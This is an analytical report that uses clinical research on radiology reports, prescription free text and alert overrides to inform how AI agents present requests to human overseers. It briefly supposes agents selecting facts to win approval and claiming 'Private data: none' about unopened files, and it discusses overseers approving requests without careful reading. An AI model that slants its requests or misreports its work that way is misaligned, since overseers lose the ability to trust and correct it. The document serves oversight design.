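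The computer program also wrote in sentences and filtered out false readings, but staff did no better with its text than with graphs. The experts' summaries were longer and more coherent, and more often grouped related measurements. Staff probably benefited more from this selection and grouping than from the sentences themselves. An agent that wants approval has a reason to select facts differently, as Milgrom's salesman did, so overseers can't assume that its prose will help them in the same way.

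### Checking a rule instead of an action

Some requests ask for more than one action. Codex, for example, lets an overseer accept both a command and a change to the rules for future commands. Approving a rule is harder than approving an action, because the overseer has to think about everything the rule would allow.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people a simple game of capture the flag, played by robots on a grid, and a set of constraints on the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether the constraints were valid (every plan that obeyed them would win), whether no plan could satisfy them, or whether they allowed a plan in which blue might lose. The constraints appeared as a formula in signal temporal logic (a notation for conditions that must hold over time), as an indented English translation of the formula, or as a decision tree.

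Participants were right only 45% of the time on average, and the format made no significant difference. Half of the constraint sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants usually judged constraints valid, even when the constraints allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found a single winning plan. An overseer who did the same with an agent's rule would have a high unsafe approval rate.

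Participants tended to prefer the English version, and several said it helped to have the symbols spelled out. But the English didn't make them more accurate, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The 13 participants who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such constraints, were very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret specifications of this kind, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its authors.

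The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from better prose. The English version translated the formula piece by piece and left readers to work out the consequences. A sentence such as "these rules would let a blue robot run into a red one" would have stated one of those consequences directly. Siu and colleagues propose, but did not test, showing examples of what a specification permits. Similarly, if an agent asked for standing permission to delete temporary files, an overseer could see a list of the files the rule would cover today.

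### What a form does to the writer

In most of these experiments, the researchers converted the information from one form to another. In practice, the writer usually composes the message in the required form, and Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck suspected that doing so could change how a radiologist thinks about a case.

Annette Johnson, a radiologist, tested the effect on writers with 34 trainees and 25 brain MRI cases from patients with suspected strokes. Before writing each report, the trainee watched a video of Johnson interpreting the scan. Everyone therefore had the same findings, and the remaining task was to report them. In the first round, all the trainees dictated free text. Four months later they reported the same cases again, and 18 of them used software that turned phrases from menus into complete sentences. AuntMinnie's *Radiology residents score lower using structured reports* gives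 the average scores out of 100:

| Group | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 2 | Completeness, round 1 | Completeness, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text both times | 91.4 | 92.4 | 67.8 | 71.7 |
| Free text, then structured | 91.5 | 88.7 | 68.7 | 54.3 |

The group that kept dictating improved slightly, while the group that switched to the software got worse. Allowing for that improvement, the software lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and completeness by 18.3 points.

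The scoring gave free text no obvious advantage. Johnson took the criteria from a survey of 85 clinical faculty, and the software's menus included every scored feature. She graded all the reports herself and could presumably tell which form each one used. But she had expected the structured reports to be better, and called the result "the opposite of what we expected" in *Structured Reporting Software Creates Less Complete and Accurate Radiology Reports* (Wake Forest University School of Medicine, 2009).

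The trainees' complaints suggest that the software may explain the result. Eight of the 18 answered a follow-up survey, and seven of them criticised the software, saying for example that it was slow or kept them from including what they wanted. Six of the eight still thought structured reporting was a good idea. The menu design may also have mattered. Trainees had to select a topic before they saw its phrases, so an omitted topic may not have left an obvious blank on the screen. The study tested only one product, and a form that showed every field at once might have produced more complete reports.

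*The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck ultrasound reports* (Weimer, Künzel and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect in the opposite direction. The researchers randomly assigned 128 doctors on an ultrasound course to write free text or use an online template. Each doctor received two cases with patient histories and images. The structured reports scored 77.3% for accuracy and 72.4% for completeness, while the free-text reports scored 12.5% and 20.5%.

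Specialists wrote a model report for each case, and doctors earned accuracy points for matching its explicit statements that healthy structures were normal, as well as for describing the disease. A template that prompts for every structure makes the points for healthy structures easy to earn, whereas a doctor writing freely may mention only what is wrong. The free-text group's score of 12.5% therefore doesn't show that it got almost everything wrong.

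Suppose a case is worth 35 points, 30 for healthy structures and five for the disease. These figures are invented, though the real maximum was between 30 and 37 points depending on the case. A free-text report that describes the disease perfectly and mentions nothing else would score 14%, while a template that marks every healthy structure as normal but gets the disease entirely wrong would score 86%. Weimer and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour structured reports and that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better diagnosis.

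Statements that something is normal can still be valuable, because readers can't tell whether an unmentioned item was checked. In an earlier study that AuntMinnieEurope mentions, half of clinicians believed that if a report didn't mention an organ, the radiologist hadn't looked at it. But Weimer and colleagues told the doctors to report as unremarkable any structure that the images didn't show, so some of the points rewarded statements for which the doctor had no direct evidence. An agent that wrote "Private data: none" about a file it had never opened would likewise earn points for completeness without evidence.

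### Why ratings can't settle the question

*Impact of structured reporting on interpretability of PSMA PET/CT in prostate cancer* (Biechele, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Weimer and colleagues. PSMA PET/CT scans detect a protein found at high levels on prostate-cancer cells. The researchers rebuilt the original free-text reports for 50 patients with template software, without looking at the images again. A urologist and a nuclear-medicine physician rated both versions.

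They judged that 83% of the free-text reports had enough detail for planning surgery, compared with 55% of the structured ones. For choosing between surgery and conservative treatment, the figures were 91% and 76%. They noticed missing information in 36% of the free-text reports and 54% of the structured ones. Both versions nearly always answered the referring doctor's main question.

One patient's reports show how standard phrases can distort a finding. After treatment, the free-text report stated that the cancerous lymph nodes had shrunk and no longer showed significant PSMA expression. The structured report described the same nodes as having "malignancy-typical increased PSMA expression" before adding that they had shrunk and that the expression had visibly decreased. A hurried reader could think the nodes were still active. The structured report also placed a harmless liver cyst in a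 different segment of the liver than the free-text report did.

This design put the template at a disadvantage. Because the researchers worked only from the finished free text, the template could not prompt anyone to check the scan for something they had missed. The free text was also unusually good. It was divided by body region and followed local reporting standards, and two senior specialists reviewed every report. It was close to what this report calls a mixed format. The two raters worked at the same hospital and were probably used to its reporting style.

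The figures of 83% and 55% also record opinions. The raters judged whether the information was sufficient for planning an operation, but nobody planned one from each version and compared the results. Readers in other studies have given the opposite opinion. *Structured Radiology Reports Are More Complete and More Effective than Unstructured Reports* (Marcovici, Stamoulis and colleagues, 2013) found that raters favoured structured reports of chest X-rays. In *Structured reporting of B-mode, color Doppler, and CEUS in testicular tumor assessment*, urologists rated structured ultrasound reports as more readable, but rated the two forms about equally as a basis for clinical decisions and surgical planning.

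In surveys, too, physicians tend to prefer structured reports. In *Radiology report*, 67.1% of referring physicians preferred structured reports and 17.1% preferred free text, although the article also cites several studies in which format had no significant effect on reading time or comprehension. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* reports that 16 of 18 radiologists found a structured report more useful than a free-text one, but they were on the panel developing the template. The 51 physicians surveyed for *Implementation of structured reporting in clinical routine* also rated structured reports more highly, but insisted that reports would always need some unstructured content.

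Language models can now do the restructuring, which makes it easy to offer readers whichever form they like. Busch, Marka and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary attitudes towards LLM-structured oncologic CT reports*, had a model convert five invented free-text cancer reports into templates. Sixty-six radiologists, technologists, oncologists and medical students rated the free-text versions first and the structured ones at least four weeks later. Structured reports did better on 11 of 12 questions, all except readability, with the largest gains for clinical usefulness and for how easily readers could find information. The eight oncologists, the readers most likely to base treatment on such reports, showed no significant preference on any question, although a real preference could easily go undetected in a group that small.

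Everyone saw the free text first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases a second time. The researchers who designed the templates also wrote the free-text reports, and may not have written them as well as a radiologist who relies on prose every day.

Readers also rated the structured reports as more complete, at 7.2 out of 9 on average compared with 6.5 for the originals. But the structured versions should have contained no additional findings. The model had instructions to preserve each report's content and to write "N/A" wherever the original had nothing for a field in the template, and two radiologists checked every conversion against its source. Readers apparently took a full set of labels, including labels on missing information, as a sign of a more thorough report.

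## Prescription records: what happens when fields and free text are mixed

Most of the radiology experiments compared fields with free text, but many real requests, including prescriptions, contain both. Researchers have examined more than two million electronic prescriptions to see what prescribers entered in the fields and in the free-text note.

### One prescription, two doses

*Effect of EHR User Interface Changes on Internal Prescription Discrepancies* (Turchin, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of a prescription that contradicts itself. The fields read "1 capsule po tid", shorthand for one capsule by mouth three times a day, but the free-text note reads "take 2 tablets three times a day". A patient who follows the note takes six a day instead of three. The drug is also listed as a capsule in the fields and a tablet in the note.

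Turchin and colleagues describe two main ways the fields and the note end up disagreeing. Sometimes the prescriber accepts the default values in the fields and types the real prescription in the note, often because the dose changes during treatment and is slow to enter in fields. The note is then right. In other cases, the fields and the note agree at first, but somebody later edits one and forgets the other. The edited one is then right, whether it is the fields or the note.

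A rule such as "trust the note" would therefore give some patients the wrong dose. The pharmacist can look for clues elsewhere in the prescription. For example, an order for 42 capsules to last seven days would fit six a day. If the prescriber has stated what the drug is for, the usual dose might also show which instruction is right. If such clues don't resolve the contradiction, the pharmacist has to ask the prescriber. At a Veterans Affairs hospital in Houston, pharmacists must call the prescriber if resolving a contradiction would change the drug, dose, route or schedule, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Inconsistent communication within CPOE poses significant safety risks* (2009).

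Asking the medical practice doesn't always resolve a prescription problem. *Reasons and Outcomes of Pharmacy-Initiated Communication with Medical Practices*, a German study of prescription problems of all kinds, quotes a pharmacy that gave up after 24 hours and sent the patient back to the practice. Another pharmacy couldn't reach anyone about an urgent treatment, and the patient went without it. In most cases, though, patients got the original prescription or a suitable alternative.

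A contradiction can also be useful, because it shows the pharmacist that something is wrong. If the prescriber had accepted the wrong default and written no note, the prescription would have looked normal. Turchin and colleagues cite earlier research on the blood thinner warfarin in which contradictory prescriptions may have reduced the risk of serious bleeding, possibly because pharmacists who noticed the conflict were more likely to counsel the patient. In the auditor example, a field reading "summary totals" beside a note about invoice rows would likewise show the overseer that something is wrong.

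### How often the fields and the note disagree

Singh, Mani and colleagues asked pharmacists at the Houston hospital to report new prescriptions whose fields and comments disagreed (*Prescription errors and outcomes related to inconsistent information*, 2009). Over four months, the pharmacists reported 532 of 55,992, or 0.95%. Palchuk, Fang and colleagues found contradictions in 16.1% of 2,914 prescriptions, about 17 times the Houston rate (*An unintended consequence of electronic prescriptions*, 2010).

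Much of the gap comes from which prescriptions each group counted. The Houston figure is a share of all new prescriptions, including those with no free text that could contradict the fields. Palchuk and colleagues looked only at prescriptions with free text.

| Study | Prescriptions counted | Share with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, pharmacists' reports | 55,992 new prescriptions, with or without a comment | 0.95% |
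| Singh and colleagues, researchers' own check | 491 with a comment | 5.3% |
| Palchuk and colleagues | 2,914 with free text | 16.1% |
| Turchin and colleagues | 954,446 with a note that could conflict with the fields | 18.4% |

Pharmacists had reported none of the 26 contradictions that Singh and colleagues found in their own check, but that doesn't mean they missed nearly all contradictions. Their reports covered only new prescriptions, whereas the researchers drew this sample from 157,055 prescriptions with comments, including refills. Extending the 5.3% rate to all prescriptions, with and without comments, the researchers estimated that about 1% contained a contradiction, close to the rate that pharmacists reported.

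Even among prescriptions with notes, Palchuk and Turchin found about three times the Houston rate. They studied different prescribers and software than the Houston study did, and may have defined a contradiction differently. Turchin and colleagues also excluded 34 common notes that couldn't conflict with anything, such as "take with food". Including them would lower the rate to about 17%. Their software for finding contradictions missed 24% of the real ones and was wrong about 16% of those it flagged, but these errors largely cancel out. Two pharmacy students who read 1,000 of the prescriptions found contradictions in 20%.

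Singh and colleagues judged that about 20% of these errors could have caused moderate to severe harm, and the dose was the most common point of disagreement. *Clinician Perceptions on the Use of Free-Text Communication Orders* reports that in Palchuk and colleagues' sample, 83.8% of contradictions could have harmed the patient and 16.8% could have led to hospital admission or death.

None of these studies had a comparison group that used only fields or only free text. Even if they had, comparing the formats by their rate of contradictions would be misleading, because a prescription with only one part can't contradict itself. If a prescriber picks the wrong dose in an order with no note, a search for contradictions will miss the error.

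Finding such errors requires a separate record of what the prescriber meant. Cochran, Klepser and Morien (2014), in *From physician intent to the pharmacy label*, compared doctors' chart notes with the electronic prescriptions and the pharmacy labels, and often found discrepancies where someone had typed free text. Åstrand, Montelius and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of ePrescription quality*, did have a comparison group, but it consisted of non-electronic prescriptions, so the study tested how prescriptions are sent rather than whether fields are better than free text.

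### Ignored fields and missing fields

A prescriber may write something in a note because they ignored the field for it or because no such field exists. Prescribers who ignore fields need better habits or better software, but a missing field means the form itself needs to be improved.

Reviewers read 26,341 notes, a random sample of the three million that prescribers sent to US community pharmacies in one week of November 2013. They classified 66.1% as inappropriate, meaning the note contained information that the national prescribing standard already had a field for. Another 28.6% were appropriate, and 5.3% were irrelevant to the pharmacist. The reviewers found 3,841 cases where directions in the note conflicted with those in the proper field, about one for every seven notes, which is close to Palchuk and colleagues' rate.

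The 66.1% may overstate how often prescribers ignored a field on their screen. The reviewers checked whether the standard had a field, not whether the prescriber's screen showed it, and the notes came from 492 different software systems.

The appropriate notes show where the form fell short. They contained 7,785 pieces of appropriate content. For 47.3% of these, the standard's designers had approved fields that were not yet in use. Another 9.6% were requests to cancel a prescription, which had their own message type, but few systems supported it. The remaining 43.1%, or 3,355 pieces, apparently had no field in either version. Since a note can contain several pieces, these appeared in at most one note in eight.

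Most prescriptions have no note. *Evaluating the Appropriateness of Free Text Notes in Electronic Prescriptions Across Time* (Surescripts, 2021) gives figures for a later sample which imply that about 16% of prescriptions under the same standard had one. Fields may therefore have failed to cover something in only about 2% of prescriptions. The share is probably higher for agents' requests, which are more varied. Surescripts runs the network that carries these prescriptions and encourages prescribers to use fields, so its staff may also have been quick to call a note unnecessary.

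A structured form for cancellations doesn't help when prescribers write them elsewhere. In *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions*, Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018) found instructions to stop or replace an earlier prescription in 9,735 of 1.4 million new ones (0.7%), mostly in the notes. One prescriber wrote "Please d/c rx for #60 sent a few minutes ago", where "d/c" means discontinue. Another typed "Cancel Brillinta order" in the field for the drug's name. At the network's average of 4.1 million new prescriptions a day, 0.7% would be more than 28,000 prescriptions a day with such instructions.

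A dedicated cancellation message had existed since 2010, but it worked only if both the prescriber's software and the pharmacy's supported it. Support was optional, and neither side had much reason to pay for it before the other did. Prescribers could delete a drug from their own records without realising that the pharmacy was not notified. Writing the cancellation as a note in a new prescription did send it to the pharmacy, but if the pharmacist overlooked the note, the patient could end up with both the old drug and the new one.

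### What free-text directions leave out

Directions to the patient, such as "take 1 tablet by mouth once daily", are usually sent as free text, even though the standard has a structured version. Prescribers used the structured version in 1% of new prescriptions in 2016 and 4% in 2018, according to HIT Consultant (2019).

*Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions* (Yang, Ward-Charlerie et al., 2018) examined the free-text directions in 25,000 prescriptions. Prescribers worded "take 1 tablet by mouth once daily" in 832 ways, including "1 (one) Tablet, Oral, QD". A pharmacist can read most of these easily, so the variety mainly causes trouble for software.

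Omissions are a more serious problem. Pharmacy technicians judged that 10.1% of the directions were likely to cause confusion or delay at the pharmacy. Of the 3,025 problems they found, 73% involved a missing dose, frequency or place to apply the drug. One prescription for atenolol, a heart drug, gave only "BID" (twice a day) as directions, without the number of tablets. Contradictions and nonsense, such as "daily, M W Friday (not daily)", made up less than a tenth of the problems.

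The atenolol prescriber would probably have noticed an empty box beside "Number of tablets", and software could have blocked the prescription. But Yang and colleagues had no structured directions for comparison, and the rate depends on how strict the reviewers are. The reviewers faulted 93% of directions to apply a product to the affected area twice a day, mostly for not stating the amount or the place. Another study, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, found at least one quality issue in about half of all directions.

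In the same sample, 25 directions accounted for 51% of prescriptions. Another 3,223 directions appeared three times or fewer, and together they made up 16% of prescriptions. One was to put a drop in the right eye every 15 minutes for an hour, then every hour for the rest of the day, and then four times a day. A menu would work well for the common directions, but a form that could express all the rare ones would be slow to use.

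### Orders that avoid the form altogether

Hospital software often lets doctors send nurses free-text orders, which consist only of a text box, for tasks such as changing a bandage. Kandaswamy, Grimes and colleagues sampled 26,524 of the 667,429 such orders that doctors at six US hospitals wrote in 2017 (*Free-text CPOE orders used as workaround for communicating medication information*). Although drugs have their own structured orders, 42% of the sampled orders contained information about medication. Doctors used more of them to tell nurses to stop a drug (22%) than to give one (7%).

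When a drug order is typed as free text instead of entered in fields, software can't check it for a dangerous dose or an interaction with another drug. Pharmacists usually can't see it, and it doesn't appear in the record that nurses follow when they give drugs.

Some doctors had little choice but to use free text. One wanted a nurse to give a blood-pressure drug, measure the pressure again after an hour, and give a second drug only if the reading was above 175. The structured order could not express that condition. In other cases, local practice probably mattered as much as the form. At one hospital 26% of free-text orders concerned medication and at another 62% did, although both used the same software. Doctors may not have typed all of these orders themselves. The most common drug was naloxone, an opioid antidote, and some of the orders seem to have come from ready-made bundles.

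The eight doctors and eight nurses interviewed for *Clinician Perceptions* mostly blamed the structured orders, which they found slow and incomplete. There was no structured order for pausing a drug temporarily or for telling a nurse that a central line (a tube into a large vein) was ready to use. They also used free text to explain the reason for a request, which reassured the person carrying it out.

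Some clinicians sent the same information twice on purpose. One nurse explained, "If they do not check this thing, they will check this other thing." A second copy makes it less likely that everyone will miss the message, but the copies can contradict each other if someone updates only one. Doctors didn't routinely cancel old free-text orders, so outdated ones stayed in the chart beside newer instructions.

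### Notes and messages that nobody acts on

Free text can preserve context only if the right person sees it. Kandaswamy and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ai and others of a comment box that didn't transmit its contents to the pharmacy. In 11.7% of prescriptions, the prescriber had used the box for information meant for the pharmacist. About a third of the comments that pharmacists couldn't see could have led to significant or severe harm if nobody passed them on.

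Similar failures appear in safety reports. Kazi, Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Free Text as Part of Electronic Health Record Orders*, analysed 329 reports from Pennsylvania that mentioned special instructions or comments on an order. In 18.8% of them, the instructions contradicted the order or other information. Staff had not seen the instructions in 7.6% and had no way to view them in another 3.3%. The error reached the patient in 73.9% of reports. These percentages don't measure how often free text causes harm, because nobody files a report when a colleague reads a note and follows it. But they do show that, besides contradictions, mixed orders can fail because staff don't or can't see the instructions.

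Pharmacists also send messages in the other direction, asking doctors to change a prescription. These messages resemble an agent's request more closely than prescriptions do, because the sender has spotted a problem and needs someone else's decision. In *Pharmacist-Physician Communications in a Highly Computerised Hospital*, Pontefract, Hodson and colleagues (2016) studied 34,506 of these messages from one year at a hospital in Birmingham, England. A pharmacist could attach up to 255 characters of free text to a prescription. An "R" icon then appeared beside the drug, and anyone who clicked it could read the message and sign it off.

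Staff signed off only 46.6% of the messages, and pharmacists signed off nearly as many as junior doctors. The researchers could check whether the requested change took place for 9,991 messages. It did for 35.8% of them, and for only about 20% within 24 hours. Requests about high-risk drugs were slightly less likely to succeed than others.

Sign-offs also did not reliably show whether staff had acted on a message. Staff signed off messages from the most senior pharmacists less often than those from the most junior, but were more likely to do what the senior pharmacists asked. Counting only sign-offs would have made the senior pharmacists look less effective.

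The low success rate doesn't show that free text is a bad way to ask. The hospital had no structured messages for comparison, and some doctors may have had good reasons to refuse. More importantly, the system didn't send the message to a named person or require anyone to open it, so even a well-structured message could have gone unread behind the same icon. An agent that pauses until it gets an answer avoids this problem, although it can't make the overseer read carefully.

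*The impact of electronic prescribing systems on healthcare professionals' working practices*, a systematic review, found 12 papers on how such systems affected communication between professions. Five reported that staff would rather speak than use electronic messages, three found that the system had made communication worse, and two found that it had improved communication.

### Attempts to repair mixed forms

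The simplest fix is a reminder. *Evaluation of a User Guidance Reminder to Improve the Quality* (Dhavle, Corley and colleagues, 2014) tested one inside the notes box, following the same 97 prescribers before and after it was introduced. The rate of patient directions in the notes fell from 2.8% to 1.8% within three months and stayed there a year later. Prescribers also wrote fewer notes overall, down 22% after three months and 18.7% after 15 months.

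The study had no control group, so we can't be sure that the reminder caused the fall. The reminder may also have discouraged people from writing notes that the pharmacist needed, but we can't tell because the researchers counted only misplaced directions.

Turchin and colleagues examined a series of changes to the software at a group of Massachusetts hospitals and clinics, using about 10,000 prescriptions with notes from each month between 2004 and 2011. Two changes coincided with significantly fewer contradictions:

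| Change | Fewer contradictions per month, of about 10,000 prescriptions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "As directed" added to the menu for frequency | 195 | 92 to 299 |
| Pop-up reminder not to contradict the fields | 145 | 15 to 276 |

The sample contained about 1,800 contradictions in an average month, so each change removed roughly a tenth of them or slightly less. The evidence for the reminder is weaker. When the designers removed the reminder two years later, the number of contradictions didn't rise significantly, but they moved the notes box on the same day, which may have hidden an increase. This study had no control group either, but an unrelated change to the software had no effect, as the researchers expected.

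"As directed" worked because it let prescribers with complicated doses refer to the note instead of leaving a false default such as "three times a day" beside the real instructions. Prescribers had always been able to type "as directed" themselves, so the designers had only made the option easier to see. However, software can't check a frequency of "as directed" as it can check "three times a day". The equivalent for an agent's request is a permitted value such as "doesn't fit, see note", which is less informative than an accurate entry but much better than a wrong one.

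A more ambitious repair is to add the missing fields. By 2021, some prescribers' software used a newer version of the national standard, with fields for much of what people had been writing in notes. Surescripts' study that year compared notes under the two versions in a sample of 5,000. Notes were inappropriate or unnecessary about as often under the new version (72.00%) as under the old one (71.28%). When the reviewers also counted any content that had a field in the new version as inappropriate, the share rose to 89.24%. About six in ten of the notes that had seemed justified therefore contained something that now had its own field.

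About 13% of prescriptions in the new version had notes, compared with 16% in the old one. If the new fields had caused this drop, the notes they made unnecessary should have declined much more than the rest, but both kinds fell by about a fifth. The study compared different groups of prescribers, and some software may have adopted the new version without showing all its fields. Still, the results give little reason to think that people will use a field just because a standard contains it.

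Surescripts' *Note*, its current guidance for software developers, recommends placing the notes box near the end of the form, perhaps behind an extra click, and offering standard codes for common notes. It also recommends clearing the default directions when a prescriber switches to free text, which would prevent a leftover default from contradicting the real dose typed elsewhere. If the directions fit neither the structured tool nor its free-text alternative, the guidance directs prescribers to write the prescription by hand, fax it or phone the pharmacy instead of sending it electronically.

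## Alert records: what clinicians override and what they enter as the reason

Hospitals have records of millions of alerts, including whether clinicians overrode them and, often, the reason they entered. These records show what busy people write when they have to fill in a field before they can move on to their next task.

### How an alert works

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals. When a clinician ordered a drug, the software checked it against the patient's current medication list using about 5,000 interaction rules. If an interaction was life-threatening, the clinician could not proceed without stopping the interacting drug. If it was minor, the software displayed a notice without interrupting. If it was likely to cause serious injury, the software opened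 a window that described the danger and often recommended what to do. The clinician could then cancel the order or override the alert.

To override the alert, the clinician had to choose one of five reasons: they would monitor the patient, they would adjust the dose, the patient had already taken both drugs together without trouble, there was no good alternative, or "Other". "Other" came with a text box for an explanation, but clinicians could leave it blank.

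Alerts can also recommend something that the clinician hasn't ordered. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert of this kind for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared when the doctor opened the chart, with an order for a blood-pressure drug already ticked. The doctor could accept the order, ask for a reminder at the next visit, or override the alert with a reason from a list. Accepted orders went into a basket, where the doctor still had to sign them.

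### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In most of these studies, pharmacists or physicians checked the overrides against patients' records and clinical guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. The share judged appropriate was at least 63% for allergy alerts, but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

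Newer reviews of drug-interaction alerts also find high override rates. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found a rate of 90%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reported a rate of 79.8% in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. In the studies they reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

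These ranges are so wide partly because researchers differ on what makes an override appropriate. Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of the overrides in their sample appropriate. Poly and colleagues report that another study of outpatient alerts from the same three years, by an overlapping team, found 12% of drug interaction overrides appropriate. Slight and colleagues' figure falls to 43% if we count an override as inappropriate when the clinician never carried out the action that would have made the combination safe. Their sample also came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, who may not be typical.

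Inappropriate overrides can harm patients. In an intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues describe, reviewers found actual or potential harm from the drug in 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. But only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan's review assessed clinical outcomes.

### Why dismissing alerts becomes a habit

Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts from two hospitals in Riyadh, where doctors overrode 95.2%. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts per drug ordered. Four in five of all alerts warned of a duplicate drug. A doctor who wanted to give 9 mg of the blood thinner warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could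 set off several duplicate warnings.

Two pharmacists assessed 307 of the overrides and judged 79.5% appropriate. Their sample had similar numbers of rare and common alert types, and weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the figure to about 87%. A doctor who dismissed every duplicate warning would usually be right. Doing the same with allergy warnings would be dangerous, because the pharmacists judged only 43% of overrides appropriate for alerts about newly recorded drug allergies.

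Even warnings about severe dangers can be mostly false alarms. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers initially accepted 11.8% of alerts about very severe interactions, but pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of cases. One frequent alert was triggered when patients had orders for two anticoagulants within 14 days but never took both at once.

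A calculation with invented figures shows why people stop checking alerts. Suppose 5% of alerts are true alarms, meaning the clinician ought to change the order, and checking an alert against the patient's record takes 30 seconds. Checking 100 alerts then takes 50 minutes and finds five true alarms, or 10 minutes per true alarm. If half the alerts were true alarms, finding each one would take one minute. In general, the time per true alarm is *c*/*p*, where *c* is the time per check and *p* is the share of alerts that are true alarms.

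Suppose also that one in six true alarms would lead to harm if the clinician ignored it, which is close to the intensive-care figure above. Preventing one harm then takes an hour of checking. Most patients would consider that worthwhile. But the hour is split into 120 separate interruptions, and in 119 of them ignoring the alert would have done no harm. More than half the time, 13 alerts in a row would include no true alarm. Dismissing alerts is therefore a sensible habit for a clinician deciding how to use the next 30 seconds, even if checking every alert would be better for patients overall.

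After too many irrelevant alerts, clinicians pay less attention to all of them, including the important ones, which researchers call alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as an automatic response that false alarms can produce. Alert fatigue is hard to measure, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent method across studies.

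How long an alert stays open gives some indication of how much attention clinicians pay to it. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) timed 1.2 million alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics, excluding those about drug interactions and duplicates. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under three seconds. When a new alert about high blood pressure required them to pick or type an explanation, the median time fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to six in the third. Some of this speed may be skill, since people recognise a familiar message without reading every word. Clinicians spent a median of only 49 seconds a month on inpatient alerts, so any fatigue probably came from the interruptions rather than the time lost.

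Clinicians do consider some alerts, though. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a much more selective alert, which appears when a doctor orders certain painkillers for a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Doctors overrode only 37% of these alerts. The rate was 60% for patients with a previous record of such painkillers and 4% for everyone else, which shows that doctors were taking the patient's history into account. Many presumably reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again, though that may not always be right.

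The share of an agent's requests that are worth refusing affects how carefully the overseer reads. If nearly every request is harmless, the overseer may only glance at the form, even if it is well designed.

### What clinicians enter as the reason

At the two Riyadh hospitals, a doctor who overrode an alert had to choose from a menu, after which a box appeared for free text. Alsaidan and colleagues counted the entries for all 4.2 million overrides:

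| Entry | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| Physician approved override | 43.4% |
| No overridden reason selected | 37.7% |
| Physician reviewed drug interaction | 7.8% |
| Physician clinical judgement | 5.5% |
| Physician addressed | 3.0% |
| All other entries, including free text | 2.7% |

The most common reason clinicians enter is that a physician approved the override, which the software had already recorded. The next most common entry is a menu option for giving no reason, which a reader can't mistake for an explanation.

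The doctors were not solely to blame, because no option on the menu stated a fact about the patient. The options recorded who had made or reviewed the decision, but not why. A doctor who knew that the patient had taken both drugs for years could say so only in the text box.

Doctors typed something in only 13,461 cases, or 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the rest gave real context. One doctor explained that a patient was struggling with refills due on different dates and so had received all the prescriptions that day. Someone designing a menu of override reasons would be unlikely to think of that one.

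Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected 2.8 million overrides from ten US organisations, whose menus offered clinicians between three and 100 reasons for overriding an alert. Three broad categories made up 78% of the reasons given: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk.

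In 84,911 cases, about 4% of the overrides with a reason, the clinician picked a reason that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant". Seven of the ten organisations offered irrelevant reasons like this, often because they used one menu for every kind of alert. The 4% is a minimum for careless entries, because someone who picks at random will often choose a plausible reason, and nobody can detect that from the menu choice alone.

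A short menu doesn't by itself ensure that clinicians give a reason. Two of the organisations offered only three reasons and made giving one optional. Clinicians gave a reason for 82% of overrides at one organisation and 8% at the other.

The menu for the kidney disease alert was limited in a different way. Every option except "other" was a promise to do something, so a doctor with a reason not to prescribe the drug had to choose "other" or make a promise. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, which Samal and colleagues report as 59.6%. They chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" 283 times, "will review chart" 188 times, "will discuss with patient" 179 times and "will order different dose" 11 times. Together, these promises account for 89% of the overrides.

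Many of the promises were probably sincere, because the alert appeared before the visit had properly begun, and a doctor who hasn't yet seen the patient has good reason to measure again before prescribing. One doctor typed "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Another comment was "x", but others gave facts that the menu had no option for, such as a previous dangerous reaction to the recommended type of drug or excellent readings at home.

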